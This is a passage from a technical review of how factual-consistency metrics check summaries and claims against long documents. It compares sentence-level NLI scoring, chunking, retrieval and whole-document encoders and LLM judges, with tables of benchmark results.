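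Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to split summary sentences into shorter ones. The part about the legal challenge then scored more than ten times as high on the article's first sentence as on any other. Across seven summarisation tasks, splitting raised the average AUC of SummaC-ZS from 0.638 to 0.647, though the effect varied by task. The AUC rose from 0.794 to 0.811 on government reports but fell from 0.694 to 0.673 on scientific papers and from 0.703 to 0.667 on BBC news. Splitting also can't help when a single fact needs two sentences of evidence, as Schlafly's age does.

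Schuster and colleagues are less concerned about scattered evidence. They accept that scoring sentences separately prevents a model from combining facts, but report that most sentences in their applications, which include contracts, news and the introductions to Wikipedia articles, made sense on their own. But they got much better results on contracts when the model read several sentences together.

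### Retrieve-and-predict and retrieve-and-rerank

Schuster and colleagues use sentence scores both to find evidence and to judge the claim. Their simpler method, *retrieve-and-predict*, scores every document sentence against the claim and keeps the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score. The larger score determines the verdict if it exceeds 0.5; otherwise the verdict is neutral. For the contract above, if the irrelevant fragment had an entailment score of 0.3 and the defining clause a contradiction score of 0.9 (invented numbers), the method would correctly choose contradiction.

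*Retrieve-and-rerank* adds a second reading:

1. Select the *K* sentences with the highest entailment scores and the *K* with the highest contradiction scores.
2. Join them into a new premise and run the NLI model on it with the same claim.
3. Repeat with the two groups in the opposite order, and average the results.

The second reading lets the model combine facts from distant sentences and weigh a clause that seems to support the claim against one that seems to contradict it. With *K* = 5, the new premise has up to ten sentences, or roughly 300 subword tokens. This is much longer than most training premises, but it omits most of the irrelevant text.

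Schuster and colleagues used retrieve-and-predict to roughly double F1, from 0.21 to 0.41, on DocNLI examples with short claims and premises beyond the input limit. Much of this gain could come simply from recovering the text that truncation had removed. Reranking, which compares supporting and contradicting sentences, brought no further improvement, possibly because DocNLI doesn't distinguish contradictions from neutral cases.

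Contracts are a better test of reranking. Each claim in ContractNLI is a short statement about what the contract allows or requires. The table gives F1 scores for a model not trained on contracts. The last two rows come from an easier test, in which the model received only the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence.

| Method | Contradiction | Entailment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
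| Majority vote, full agreements | 0.083 | 0.428 | 0.256 |
| Retrieve-and-predict | 0.257 | 0.573 | 0.415 |
| Retrieve-and-rerank, *K* = 1 | 0.363 | 0.659 | 0.511 |
| Retrieve-and-rerank, *K* = 5 | 0.404 | 0.652 | 0.528 |
| Majority vote, marked evidence only | 0.239 | 0.645 | 0.442 |
| NLI model, marked evidence only | 0.661 | 0.904 | 0.782 |

Reranking raised the average from 0.415 to 0.528, and the gain was larger on contradictions. Most of the improvement came with *K* = 1, when the model read just two sentences together. Some clauses probably seem to support a claim until the model also reads the clause that limits them.

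Having to find the evidence must account for only part of the gap between 0.528 and 0.782, because the test with marked evidence also leaves out neutral cases, for which annotators had nothing to mark. On full agreements, a model can wrongly label a neutral claim as entailed or contradicted, and each such error lowers its F1 score. Without neutral cases, even the majority vote rises from 0.256 to 0.442.

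Retrieval still fails fairly often. The model's top-ranked sentence was one of the marked passages 61% of the time. This is a strong result, since random selection would succeed less than 1% of the time, but the second reading can't recover evidence that the first one missed. Training on contracts also removed most of the benefit of reranking. The average after this training was 0.637 without reranking, 0.639 with *K* = 1 and 0.619 with *K* = 5.

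### Averaging claims or taking the lowest

After scoring each claim, a metric must combine the scores into a single score for the output. Metrics usually take the average, but this can hide a single false claim, as it does in question-answering metrics. In the example from Laban and colleagues, the average is 0.67, but the lowest score is 0.04, which reveals the unsupported claim.

Tests of the two rules disagree:

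| Test | Measure | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS, six news datasets | balanced accuracy | 72.1% | 68.8% |
| Retrieve-and-rerank, same datasets | balanced accuracy | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| HaluEval summaries | ROC AUC | 0.683 | 0.633 |
| HaluEval summaries | F1 | 0.623 | 0.648 |

The first row comes from Laban and colleagues and the second from Schuster and colleagues. The last two come from *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026), which tested 2,000 news summaries from HaluEval, a benchmark in which ChatGPT wrote the inconsistent summaries. Faujdar and Kadvani compared each summary sentence with 800-character passages of the article instead of single article sentences. Both rules had a higher AUC than a single NLI run on the first 800 characters of the article, which scored 0.567, but they required about twenty times as many runs.

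When the lowest sentence score is used for the whole summary, the summary fails if one supported claim scores low because its evidence is spread over two sentences. Reranking should reduce such errors, which may be why the lowest score did as well as the average in the second row but not in the first. The two rows also use different NLI models, so this is only a guess.

On HaluEval, averaging the sentence scores ranked summaries better, but taking the lowest score gave a higher F1 for detecting inconsistent ones. Faujdar and Kadvani describe the lowest score as the more sensitive detector. A developer who wants to catch as many faulty summaries as possible might accept its extra false alarms.

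Long summaries are a problem for both rules. Summaries of the government reports average 15 sentences. If one sentence scores zero and the others score one, the average is 0.93 and the lowest score is zero. Both results are the same whether that sentence is false or the metric missed the evidence for it.

According to Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, researchers had tested both rules mainly on texts of a few hundred words with summaries of two or three sentences. They tried giving summary sentences different weights. A program called a discourse parser arranges the summary as a tree, with the main statements near the root and supporting details further away. Inconsistent sentences tended to be further from the root, so the method lowers the scores of such sentences:

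adjusted score = *s*^(1 + *m* − *x*)

Here *s* is the original score, *x* measures how close the sentence is to the root, and *m* is the average of *x* over the summary. If *m* is 0.5, a score of 0.60 becomes 0.51 for a sentence with *x* = 0.2 and 0.70 for one with *x* = 0.8 (invented numbers). A second adjustment accounts for each sentence's complexity, because complex sentences contained more errors.

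When Zhong and Litman applied the weights to AlignScore, an NLI-based metric that averages its scores over the summary's sentences, the gains were small and uneven. AUC rose from 0.775 to 0.812 on scientific papers and from 0.735 to 0.766 on legal opinions, but fell from 0.565 to 0.540 on meeting transcripts. The average over five tasks, which did not include the legal opinions, barely changed, from 0.658 to 0.657. The legal set has only 50 summaries, so its gain could easily be due to chance.

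### Why SummaC-ZS could still decline with length

In *TRUE*, SummaC-ZS was less accurate on documents longer than 200 tokens, even though it never gives the NLI model a long premise. On the shortest datasets in that study, the document is one or two sentences long and the output is usually a single sentence, so SummaC-ZS has few scores to combine and is almost the same as an NLI model run on one pair.

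On news summaries, both the maximum and the average affect the score. BBC articles in a similar benchmark average 16 sentences, and CNN and Daily Mail articles average 23. At an error rate of 2%, the chance of a false match would be 28% for the BBC articles and 37% for the CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 2% to 4% for a document of one or two sentences. News summaries probably also combine facts from several sentences more often than simple FEVER claims do. CNN and Daily Mail summaries have nearly three sentences on average, so the high scores of two true sentences can offset the low score of a false one.

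These problems could cause a decline even if the NLI model judged individual pairs just as well. They can't be the whole explanation, because the two end-to-end metrics also declined, and the switch from FEVER to news summaries affects all three metrics.

The software's default scoring may also have contributed. *TRUE* used the public SummaC code, which by default subtracts the contradiction score from the entailment score. Using the VitaminC model, Glover and colleagues compared this default with the entailment score alone. Subtraction lowered balanced accuracy from 75.1% to 69.0% when they split the document into sentences, but only from 76.4% to 75.8% when they kept it whole. Zhang and colleagues also found that the entailment score alone worked much better.

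This pattern would make sense if false contradictions accumulate in the same way as false matches. Scoring a document as a whole gives one contradiction score per claim, while scoring a 20-sentence article sentence by sentence gives 20, and an unrelated sentence that seems to conflict with a true claim could lower that claim's score. SummaC-ZS would then lose the guarantee that extra text never lowers the score of a supported claim. If *TRUE* kept the default setting, some of the decline it measured may come from subtracting contradiction scores and would disappear if the metric used only entailment scores.

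## Scoring larger passages and retrieved evidence

A single sentence often doesn't contain all the evidence for a claim, and a whole document can be too long for an NLI model to judge reliably. Many metrics therefore score chunks of intermediate length.

The right length depends on how far apart the evidence is. Suppose that a claim needs two sentences that are *g* sentences apart, and that the metric cuts the document every *L* sentences, starting at a random point. The chance that a cut separates the two is *g*/*L*, or 100% once *g* reaches *L*:

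| Distance between the two sentences | 5-sentence chunks | 20-sentence chunks | 40-sentence chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | 20% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 15 | 100% | 75% | 37.5% |

Twenty sentences of news come to nearly 500 words, and chunks of that size would nearly always keep "Phyllis Schlafly died at home on Monday" together with "She was 92". But they would often split the evidence in government reports, where Zhang and colleagues found that scattered evidence usually spans 15 sentences or more.

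### Four designs from 2023 and 2024

SCALE, AlignScore, the MiniCheck models and LongDocFACTScore all check one output sentence at a time and keep its highest score over the passages. Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced SCALE in *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*. AlignScore dates from the same year, and Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) describe its design and retrain it on cleaner data in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*. The MiniCheck models come from *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024). LongDocFACTScore, from the 2023 paper *LongDocFACTScore* by Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou, retrieves a few short passages instead of scoring every chunk.

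| Metric | Passages scored for each claim | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | all chunks of about 350 words | RoBERTa-large, trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks |
| SCALE | all chunks of 512 subword tokens (about 390 words) | Flan-T5, a general model trained to follow instructions |
| MiniCheck | all chunks of 500 words | Flan-T5-large, trained further on 35,000 examples |
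| LongDocFACTScore | three retrieved passages of three sentences | BARTScore, which measures how likely a language model is to generate the claim from the passage |

**SCALE** needs no training of its own. Its prompt contains a chunk and the question of whether the chunk implies the claim, yes or no. The score compares the model's raw scores for the two answers:

p(supported) = exp(*s*_yes) / (exp(*s*_yes) + exp(*s*_no))

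On nine of the datasets in *TRUE*, the largest version of SCALE has an average ROC AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.815 for the NLI model tested in *TRUE*. (SCALE's published average of 0.881 also includes FEVER and VitaminC, which the averages for the other metrics exclude.) This comparison provides little evidence about chunking, because most documents in *TRUE* fit into one chunk.

Lattimer and colleagues therefore built ScreenEval, a set of 52 television scripts that average 6,073 subword tokens, or about twelve chunks. People, GPT-4 and an older summariser wrote the summaries. SCALE with Flan-T5-large had an AUC of 0.761. The question-answering metric of Fabbri and colleagues reached 0.735 but took six times as long. Metrics that score single sentences did no better than guessing, with SummaC-Conv at 0.509 and the method of Schuster and colleagues at 0.422. A line of dialogue often means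 little without the lines around it, so scripts are an especially hard test for these metrics. SCALE's lead over the question-answering metric is less certain, because the dataset lists only 168 consistent and 58 inconsistent sentences. If the AUC was calculated from those, its 95% margin of error is about 0.06.

Chunks also give SCALE a quick way to find the evidence for a verdict. It splits the script in half, scores both halves against the claim, keeps the better half and repeats until one line is left. A script of 309 lines takes about 17 runs this way, compared with 309 for scoring every line. The search found a relevant line 46% of the time, while the method of Schuster and colleagues found one 34% of the time. But the search can't recover from a wrong choice at the first split.

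Wang, Kulkarni and Qi measured an average AUC of 0.862 for **AlignScore** on the eleven datasets in *TRUE*. They also tested it on two sets of claims about research papers, each with one version limited to papers of up to 4,000 tokens and another to papers of up to 16,000. With the higher limit, the AUC fell from 0.624 to 0.594 on one set and rose from 0.718 to 0.752 on the other, so it did not consistently fall with length.

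Their retrained version used about a tenth of the data. They dropped every training passage of 512 tokens or more, because truncation might remove the evidence and make the label wrong. The retrained version scored higher than AlignScore in all four of those tests, but its scores fell with length, from 0.714 to 0.607 and from 0.825 to 0.796.

**MiniCheck** addresses the weakness that remains once a chunk contains all the evidence, which is that the model still has to combine it. Tang and colleagues generated training examples that require this:

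1. A language model splits a claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all the sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents with one sentence missing. Those that no longer support the claim become negative examples.

In one example, the claim gives the capacity of the Tijuana Stadium as 3,000. The document says that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and that renovations doubled its capacity, but it never states the new figure. Without the sentence about 1,500, the claim is unsupported. A metric that scores single sentences should reject the claim whether or not that sentence is present.

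A second set of examples starts from real news articles, and about 21,000 examples from ANLI complete the training data. The generated documents average 164 to 189 words and none exceeds 493, so the model trains on passages that fit in its 500-word chunks.

Tang and colleagues tested the resulting model on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten datasets of claims, most of them from recent language models. Its balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for the early 2024 version of GPT-4. Trained without the generated examples, the same model scored only 59.9%, so training matters at least as much as chunk size here. They also report that SummaC-ZS became faster and more accurate when they used paragraphs instead of sentences.

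MiniCheck and GPT-4 ranked in opposite order on the two datasets with the longest documents. On WiCE, which pairs Wikipedia sentences with the web pages they cite (1,683 words on average), MiniCheck scored 72.2% and GPT-4 80.4%. On ClaimVerify, which pairs answers from AI search engines with their sources (1,841 words), MiniCheck scored 74.6% and GPT-4 67.6%. Document length alone evidently doesn't determine whether chunking reduces accuracy.

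### Retrieving the evidence first

LongDocFACTScore uses a cheap comparison to choose passages and runs the expensive model only on those:

1. Convert every sentence of the document and the output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each claim *c*, compute its cosine similarity to every document sentence *dᵢ*. With the embeddings written as vectors, this is *c*·*dᵢ* / (|*c*| |*dᵢ*|).
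3. Select the *K* = 3 most similar sentences.
4. Join each one to the sentence before it and the sentence after it.
5. Score the claim against the three passages and keep the highest score.
6. Average over the *N* claims.

As a formula:

score = (1/*N*) × Σⱼ maxᵢ metric(*cⱼ* | *dᵢ*₋₁ *dᵢ* *dᵢ*₊₁), where *i* ranges over the three sentences selected for claim *j*

Adding the neighbouring sentences helps when the best match is incomplete. If retrieval finds "Phyllis Schlafly died at home on Monday", step 4 adds "She was 92" from the next sentence.

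Bishop and colleagues compared the metric with ordinary BARTScore, which truncates the document. They measured how well each agreed with annotators using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Tau is the share of summary pairs that a metric and the annotators put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Summaries | BARTScore, truncated document | LongDocFACTScore |
|---|---|---|
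| 45 of medical papers (LongSciVerify) | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 45 of physical science papers (LongSciVerify) | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 40 of medical papers (LongEval) | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The first two rows probably overstate the metric's performance. LongSciVerify annotators judged each sentence against only the two most similar passages in the paper, which Bishop and colleagues had selected by embedding similarity, much as the metric does. If retrieval missed the evidence, the annotators would not have seen it either, and their label would agree with the metric's low score. LongEval annotators considered the whole paper, and there the gain over BARTScore was only 0.07. A simple count of shared word pairs scored 0.26.

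Retrieval saves a great deal of time. Scoring fifteen summaries took 8 seconds with three retrieved passages per claim and 134 seconds with a passage around every sentence in the document.

### Tests that change only the chunk size

Several experiments varied passage size while keeping the documents and claims fixed. The most recent, in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), checks FEVER claims against retrieved chunks.

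| Test | Texts | Sizes compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | reviews, tweets and news | 1 sentence to 400 words | best at 100–200 words |
| Lattimer and colleagues | television scripts | a range extending to 1,000 subword tokens and beyond | AUC rises sharply up to 1,000 tokens |
| Bishop and colleagues | research papers | 1 or 3 sentences | tau of 0.605 and 0.610 |
| *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* | FEVER claims | 1 to 20 sentences | weak below 5 sentences, best at 15 |

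These results don't establish a single best chunk size. The test by Li and colleagues favours small chunks because it ignores false matches. SCALE uses a general-purpose model on dialogue, where context matters more. Its running time fell as chunks grew to 1,000 tokens, because fewer chunks require fewer model runs. Lattimer and colleagues nevertheless used 512-token chunks in their main experiments.

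They also measured calibration, which is how closely a score matches the actual chance of being right. Calibration error was much higher for chunks below 400 tokens than for chunks of 500 to 1,000. They suggest that a model with little context becomes overconfident about particular short passages. Taking the maximum score across chunks may add to this, since a script cut into many small chunks gives more chances for an extreme score.

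Accuracy on the FEVER test peaked at 94.3% with 15-sentence chunks and fell slightly with longer ones. But the system always used the five best chunks, so the total text grew with chunk length, from 5 sentences to as many as 100. Some of the improvement may come from retrieving more evidence.

Another option is to use passages of several sizes at once. The 2026 detector from Oukelmoun and colleagues scores each claim against the whole document and against parts as small as a sixteenth, which makes 31 passages at most. The number of passages per claim therefore doesn't grow with the document, but their length does. A sixteenth of a 750-word article is about 47 words, or two sentences, while a sixteenth of a 10,000-word report is 625 words, so even the smallest passages are too long for a typical 512-token encoder. The detector also rejects the whole output if contradiction matches or outweighs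 support for any claim, so one false contradiction among the 31 passages can be enough to reject a correct output.

### The same model with and without chunks

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on the effect of chunking. Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a later and larger MiniCheck model that can read long documents whole, once on full documents and once on chunks of about 500 words, split between sentences. In the chunked run, a claim counted as supported if any chunk supported it. Both runs used the same claims, labels and threshold of 0.5.

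The table covers the documents longer than 500 words in LLM-AggreFact's validation data. Each cell gives two percentages, first for the whole document and then for chunks. The last row averages the twelve datasets.

| Dataset | Judged "supported" | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 89.7 → 79.8 | 92.3 → 83.0 | 24.4 → 37.8 | 58.4 → 60.4 |
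| AggreFact-XSum (news summaries) | 58.3 → 52.5 | 74.4 → 67.8 | 65.1 → 69.9 | 69.7 → 68.8 |
| TofuEval (interviews) | 82.9 → 75.2 | 91.6 → 83.8 | 52.5 → 60.2 | 72.1 → 72.0 |
| TofuEval (council meetings) | 80.8 → 72.7 | 90.6 → 82.0 | 63.7 → 69.6 | 77.1 → 75.8 |
| RAGTruth-CNN (news summaries) | 90.0 → 82.6 | 93.4 → 86.0 | 61.4 → 69.7 | 77.4 → 77.8 |
| RAGTruth-News (news summaries) | 89.3 → 84.8 | 94.0 → 89.5 | 63.5 → 67.3 | 78.7 → 78.4 |
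| ClaimVerify (search answers) | 78.4 → 78.0 | 90.3 → 89.9 | 58.8 → 59.3 | 74.6 → 74.6 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia sentences) | 36.7 → 27.1 | 84.4 → 63.3 | 86.5 → 90.6 | 85.5 → 76.9 |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts) | 61.2 → 54.9 | 65.2 → 58.4 | 58.7 → 62.7 | 61.9 → 60.5 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 67.5 → 66.0 | 94.3 → 92.0 | 68.9 → 69.4 | 81.6 → 80.7 |
| RAGTruth-MARCO (answers) | 83.7 → 82.6 | 86.0 → 84.8 | 85.7 → 85.7 | 85.9 → 85.3 |
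| RAGTruth-Yelp (text from business data) | 71.6 → 63.1 | 80.9 → 71.5 | 82.7 → 85.9 | 81.8 → 78.7 |
| Average | 74.2 → 68.3 | 86.5 → 79.3 | 64.3 → 69.0 | 75.4 → 74.2 |

Chunking made the model label claims "supported" about 6 percentage points less often. The model accepted fewer supported claims on all twelve datasets and rejected more unsupported claims on eleven, with no change on the twelfth. These two effects nearly cancel, so balanced accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average. It rose on AggreFact-CNN, where the model accepted almost every claim without chunking.

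WiCE accounts for more than half of the total loss. The acceptance rate for its supported claims fell 21 points, perhaps because one Wikipedia sentence can draw on facts from all over the cited page. The dataset has only 349 validation claims, about a third of them supported, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. ClaimVerify's documents are at least as long, but its results barely changed.

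Some of the pattern could come from a change in score level rather than a loss of ability to detect inconsistencies, and balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold can't separate the two.

### Claims whose wording is spread over several chunks

To find out which claims chunking affects, Godbole and Jia compared the wording of each claim with the document and with its chunks. Their measure, R2-diff, is based on ROUGE-2 precision, the share of the claim's pairs of adjacent words that also appear in a text:

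R2-diff = ROUGE-2(document, claim) − maxₖ ROUGE-2(chunk *k*, claim)

For example, the claim "Schlafly died in Missouri aged 92" has five word pairs. If one chunk contains "Schlafly died in Missouri" (three pairs) and another contains "aged 92" (one pair), the document as a whole matches four of the five pairs and the best chunk matches three. R2-diff is then 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If a single chunk contained all four, R2-diff would be zero.

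When R2-diff was above zero, chunking changed more than 10% of verdicts from "supported" to "unsupported" on 8 of 11 datasets. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. When R2-diff was zero, fewer than 10% of verdicts changed on 9 of the 11 datasets, and Godbole and Jia attribute these changes to noise in the model's predictions. This pattern fits the idea that chunking does harm by separating evidence.

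R2-diff is only a rough guide. A common word pair such as "of the" can raise it without supporting the claim, and a paraphrased claim can depend on two distant passages while sharing no word pairs with either. Some of the changed verdicts are also corrections, since chunking led the model to reject more unsupported claims. The measure is most useful for choosing claims to check by hand, as Godbole and Jia recommend.

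### Missing evidence and false matches

Chunking produced fewer false "supported" verdicts in this experiment, probably because splitting a document breaks up false matches. Taking a maximum over more passages should, by itself, produce more false "supported" verdicts.

Suppose an obituary reports Schlafly's death on its first page and mentions a colleague aged 87 on its third. A model that reads the whole obituary may combine these details and score the false claim that she died at 87 as supported. If the details are in different chunks, neither chunk appears to support the claim. Splitting lowers the chance that any one passage will appear to support a claim, whether true or false, but adding passages raises the chance that at least one will.

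The number of passages helps to decide which effect is larger. On average, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B wrongly accepted 36% of unsupported claims when it read whole documents. If errors in different passages were independent, splitting would reduce that figure only if each passage produced false matches less often than this:

| Passages per document | Highest false-match rate per passage |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20% |
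| 4 | 10% |
| 20 | 2.2% |
| 40 | 1.1% |

Most of the documents in this test probably made two to four chunks, so the limit was easy to meet. It is much stricter for a metric that splits the same documents into 40 or more sentences. It is also strict when a 10,000-word report is split into 20 chunks of 500 words. The fall in false "supported" verdicts may therefore not carry over to much longer documents.

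Scoring too many passages may have hurt performance in the retrieval experiments. When Bishop and colleagues scored a passage around every sentence instead of only the best three, tau fell from 0.610 to 0.575. The difference is small for 90 summaries, but leaving out most of the paper seems to do little harm.

### Cutting where the text divides

Fixed-size chunks don't follow sections or topics, so a cut can fall in the middle of an argument. Zhong and Litman instead run their discourse parser on the source document as well as the summary, and cut the document where its tree divides. In their example, the first division splits a document of 688 short units into units 1–648 and 649–688, and the second splits the larger segment into 1–325 and 326–648. Any segment too long for the scoring model is then cut into ordinary 350-word chunks, so the largest chunks are no bigger than before and the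 main change is where the boundaries fall.

The table compares fixed chunks with first-level discourse segments for AlignScore and MiniCheck. MiniCheck scores each summary sentence separately here because its average AUC on the first five tasks was only 0.558 when it scored whole summaries.

| Task (ROC AUC) | AlignScore, fixed | AlignScore, discourse | MiniCheck, fixed | MiniCheck, discourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
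| Groups of news articles | 0.467 | 0.459 | 0.577 | 0.448 |
| Meeting transcripts | 0.565 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.611 |
| Government reports | 0.870 | 0.867 | 0.832 | 0.875 |
| Scientific papers | 0.775 | 0.795 | 0.787 | 0.852 |
| Chemistry papers | 0.610 | 0.642 | 0.597 | 0.636 |
| Average of these five | 0.658 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.684 |
| Legal opinions | 0.735 | 0.594 | 0.611 | 0.690 |

Both metrics improved on the two kinds of research paper, and MiniCheck also improved on government reports. These documents have clear sections, which may be why following their structure helps. The groups of news articles have no overall structure, and the parser failed on them until Zhong and Litman separated the articles. Even then, MiniCheck's score fell by 0.13. On legal opinions, the same segments lowered AlignScore's score by 0.14 and raised MiniCheck's by 0.08. This difference is probably noise, since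 the test used only 50 summaries.

Dividing the text more finely, into second-level segments, did not improve results further. The five-task average was 0.654 for AlignScore and 0.675 for MiniCheck, both slightly lower than with fixed chunks.

Combining first-level segments with the weighting of summary sentences raised the AUC on scientific papers again, to 0.828 for AlignScore and 0.863 for MiniCheck. The five-task average rose to 0.679 for AlignScore but fell to 0.673 for MiniCheck, mainly because MiniCheck dropped to 0.385 on the groups of news articles. Inconsistent sentences in those summaries often already had high scores, and Zhong and Litman found that the weighting tended to raise those scores further.

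## Reading the whole document in one pass

End-to-end scoring gives the model the whole document at once, so it never splits up the evidence for a claim. For example, an obituary might give Phyllis Schlafly's date of birth in its second paragraph and her date of death in its last. A model that reads both can work out that she died at 92, even if no passage states her age.

A model that reads the whole document in one pass has to find the evidence in much more irrelevant text, may miss it in some positions, and needs more computation. These drawbacks seem modest on documents of up to about 2,000 words. The end-to-end NLI model in *TRUE* still scored above 0.825 in the bin with the longest documents, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was about one point more accurate on whole documents than on chunks. These results may not hold for contracts, reports and novels, which can be far longer.

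### Input limits and cost

The typical input limit for encoders rose from 512 tokens in 2022 to ModernBERT's 8,192 in 2024, and general-purpose models now accept much longer inputs. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about very long documents, lists limits of 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3.2, 256,000 for GPT-5.2 and one million for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, also accepts one million, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. One million tokens is about 2,000 times the 512-token limit and enough for almost any novel.

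Long inputs take a lot of computation because standard attention makes *n*² comparisons for a document of *n* tokens. Splitting the document into chunks of *c* tokens gives *n*/*c* chunks with *c*² comparisons each, or *nc* in total. Reading the whole document in one pass therefore takes *n*/*c* times as many comparisons, or about 34 times as many for a 17,500-token document and 512-token chunks. The difference in running time is smaller, since other parts of the computation grow only in proportion to length.

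Users of commercial models pay by the token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a launch price of $10 per million input tokens. At that price, one reading of an average novel (127,324 tokens) costs about $1.27, and checking 50 claims in separate requests costs about $64. Putting all the claims in one request is much cheaper, as is reusing a stored copy of the document, which OpenAI bills at separate rates. But a model may check each claim less thoroughly when it is given many at once.

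### An encoder for 32,000 tokens

A specialised encoder needs less compute to read long documents. The one in *Fast and Faithful* is designed like ModernBERT but takes up to 32,000 tokens. It labels each token of the output as supported or unsupported.

To raise the limit, the researchers had to change how the encoder represents position. ModernBERT rotates each token's vectors by an angle that grows with the token's position, so two tokens that are *m* positions apart differ by an angle of *m*θ. Distances longer than any in training produce unfamiliar angles. The fix is to divide the slower rotations by a scaling factor *s*:

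θ′ = θ / *s*

With *s* = 4, tokens 32,000 positions apart get the angle that tokens 8,000 apart had before.

The encoder must then be trained on long texts. The usual method hides some words and trains the model to predict them, but nearby words are often enough for this, and the model lost its ability to use distant ones. The researchers therefore chose words that appeared in both halves of a text and hid them in the second half. In their example, an early passage reports that the Space Shuttle Discovery deployed the Hubble telescope, and the shuttle's name is hidden in a later sentence. They also penalised changes to the weights that had mattered most in the original model.

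The researchers tested whether the encoder could restore a word from distant evidence. With ordinary training, it failed when the evidence was more than about 1,000 tokens away, and the new method extended this limit only to about 2,000. So although the encoder accepts 32,000 tokens, it reliably uses text over only a small part of that range.

The researchers built their own test set because the documents in RAGTruth, the usual benchmark for this task, have at most 2,632 tokens. They took stories, articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, had a language model write responses based on them, and had errors inserted into half the responses. The test set has 337 examples averaging about 17,500 tokens.

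| Test | Measure | 32,000-token encoder | 8,000-token encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documents | share of errors found (recall) | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Long documents | F1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| RAGTruth | F1, by token | 0.534 | 0.616 |
| RAGTruth | F1, by output | 0.770 | 0.792 |

*Fast and Faithful* compares its new encoder on RAGTruth with the large version of *LettuceDetect* (2025), a detector built on ModernBERT. The paper describes the two as comparable on short documents, but the new encoder is clearly worse at locating errors, with a token-level F1 that is 0.08 lower.

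On long documents, the 8,000-token encoder had to work with shortened input in 95% of cases, and the researchers conclude that it missed errors because truncation had removed the evidence. But a claim whose evidence is missing should look unsupported, so truncation ought to cause false alarms more than missed errors. Truncation may have instead removed the output being checked, which comes after the document in the input. That would fit the encoder's detection rate, since it found 6% of the errors and 5% of the examples needed no shortening. The researchers don't say how they shortened the input, so this explanation is unconfirmed. If it is right, the low score doesn't measure how much the rest of the document matters.

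The full-document score is not high either. A recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.50 imply a precision of about 0.46, so more than half of the flags were wrong. The paper doesn't specify whether these figures count tokens or whole outputs. If they count outputs, flagging every output would have given an F1 of 0.67, because half of them contain errors. The paper argues that checking chunks often fails on real documents, but it does not compare the encoder with a chunk-based metric.

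The encoder is fast, though, taking about 11 milliseconds to check an example of 8,000 tokens and 63 milliseconds for one of 24,000. Stopping after 16 of its 22 layers cuts the longer time to 47 milliseconds while keeping 97% of the full model's F1 on validation data.

### What inserted errors leave out

Inserting errors produces labelled examples with little human effort, even for documents that would take a person hours to read. But the labels can be wrong, because the original response may already contain model mistakes that automatic labelling misses. Inserted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes models make.

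The inserted text may also differ in style from the text around it, which could let a detector find it without using the document. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o alter human-written summaries, then checked how predictable the text was to a small language model. The altered summaries were slightly more predictable than the originals, with a perplexity of 18.26 compared with 18.52 (lower means more predictable). Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the edits read naturally, but the difference could also be a faint trace of machine writing.

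Their own detector encodes chunks of the document and the summary separately, then combines the chunk representations with an attention layer. It reached a balanced accuracy of 67.2%, about ten points higher than GPT-4o-mini, and processed about 19 examples per second, compared with 0.8 for GPT-4o-mini. Training on the same kind of edits gave it an advantage, but Longformer had the same advantage and still failed, so the edits can't have been easy to recognise.

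Running the detector without the document would show how much it relies on such clues. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran this test on three language models using LLM-AggreFact. The models' balanced accuracy was 0.775 to 0.795 with the source and 0.565 to 0.587 without it, a little above guessing. Neither *Fast and Faithful* nor Liu and colleagues report such a test.

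### LLM judges with the same evidence in longer inputs

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether a document supports a claim. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) measured how input length affects five such judges. They took claims and their evidence sentences from three fact-checking datasets and embedded the evidence in filler from the Wikipedia article on llamas, making inputs of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. They placed the evidence at eleven positions, from the very start of the input to the very end. The claims, evidence and labels stayed the same, so this is close to the padding experiment that Levy and colleagues recommend.

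The table shows accuracy on one dataset, FEVEROUS, where half of the 4,000 claims are supported and half are refuted. The last two columns give the lowest and highest accuracy across the four input lengths, with the length in brackets.

| Judge | Claim only | Claim and evidence, no filler | Evidence at the start | Evidence in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.56 (8k) to 0.70 (2k) | 0.46 (8k) to 0.53 (4k) |
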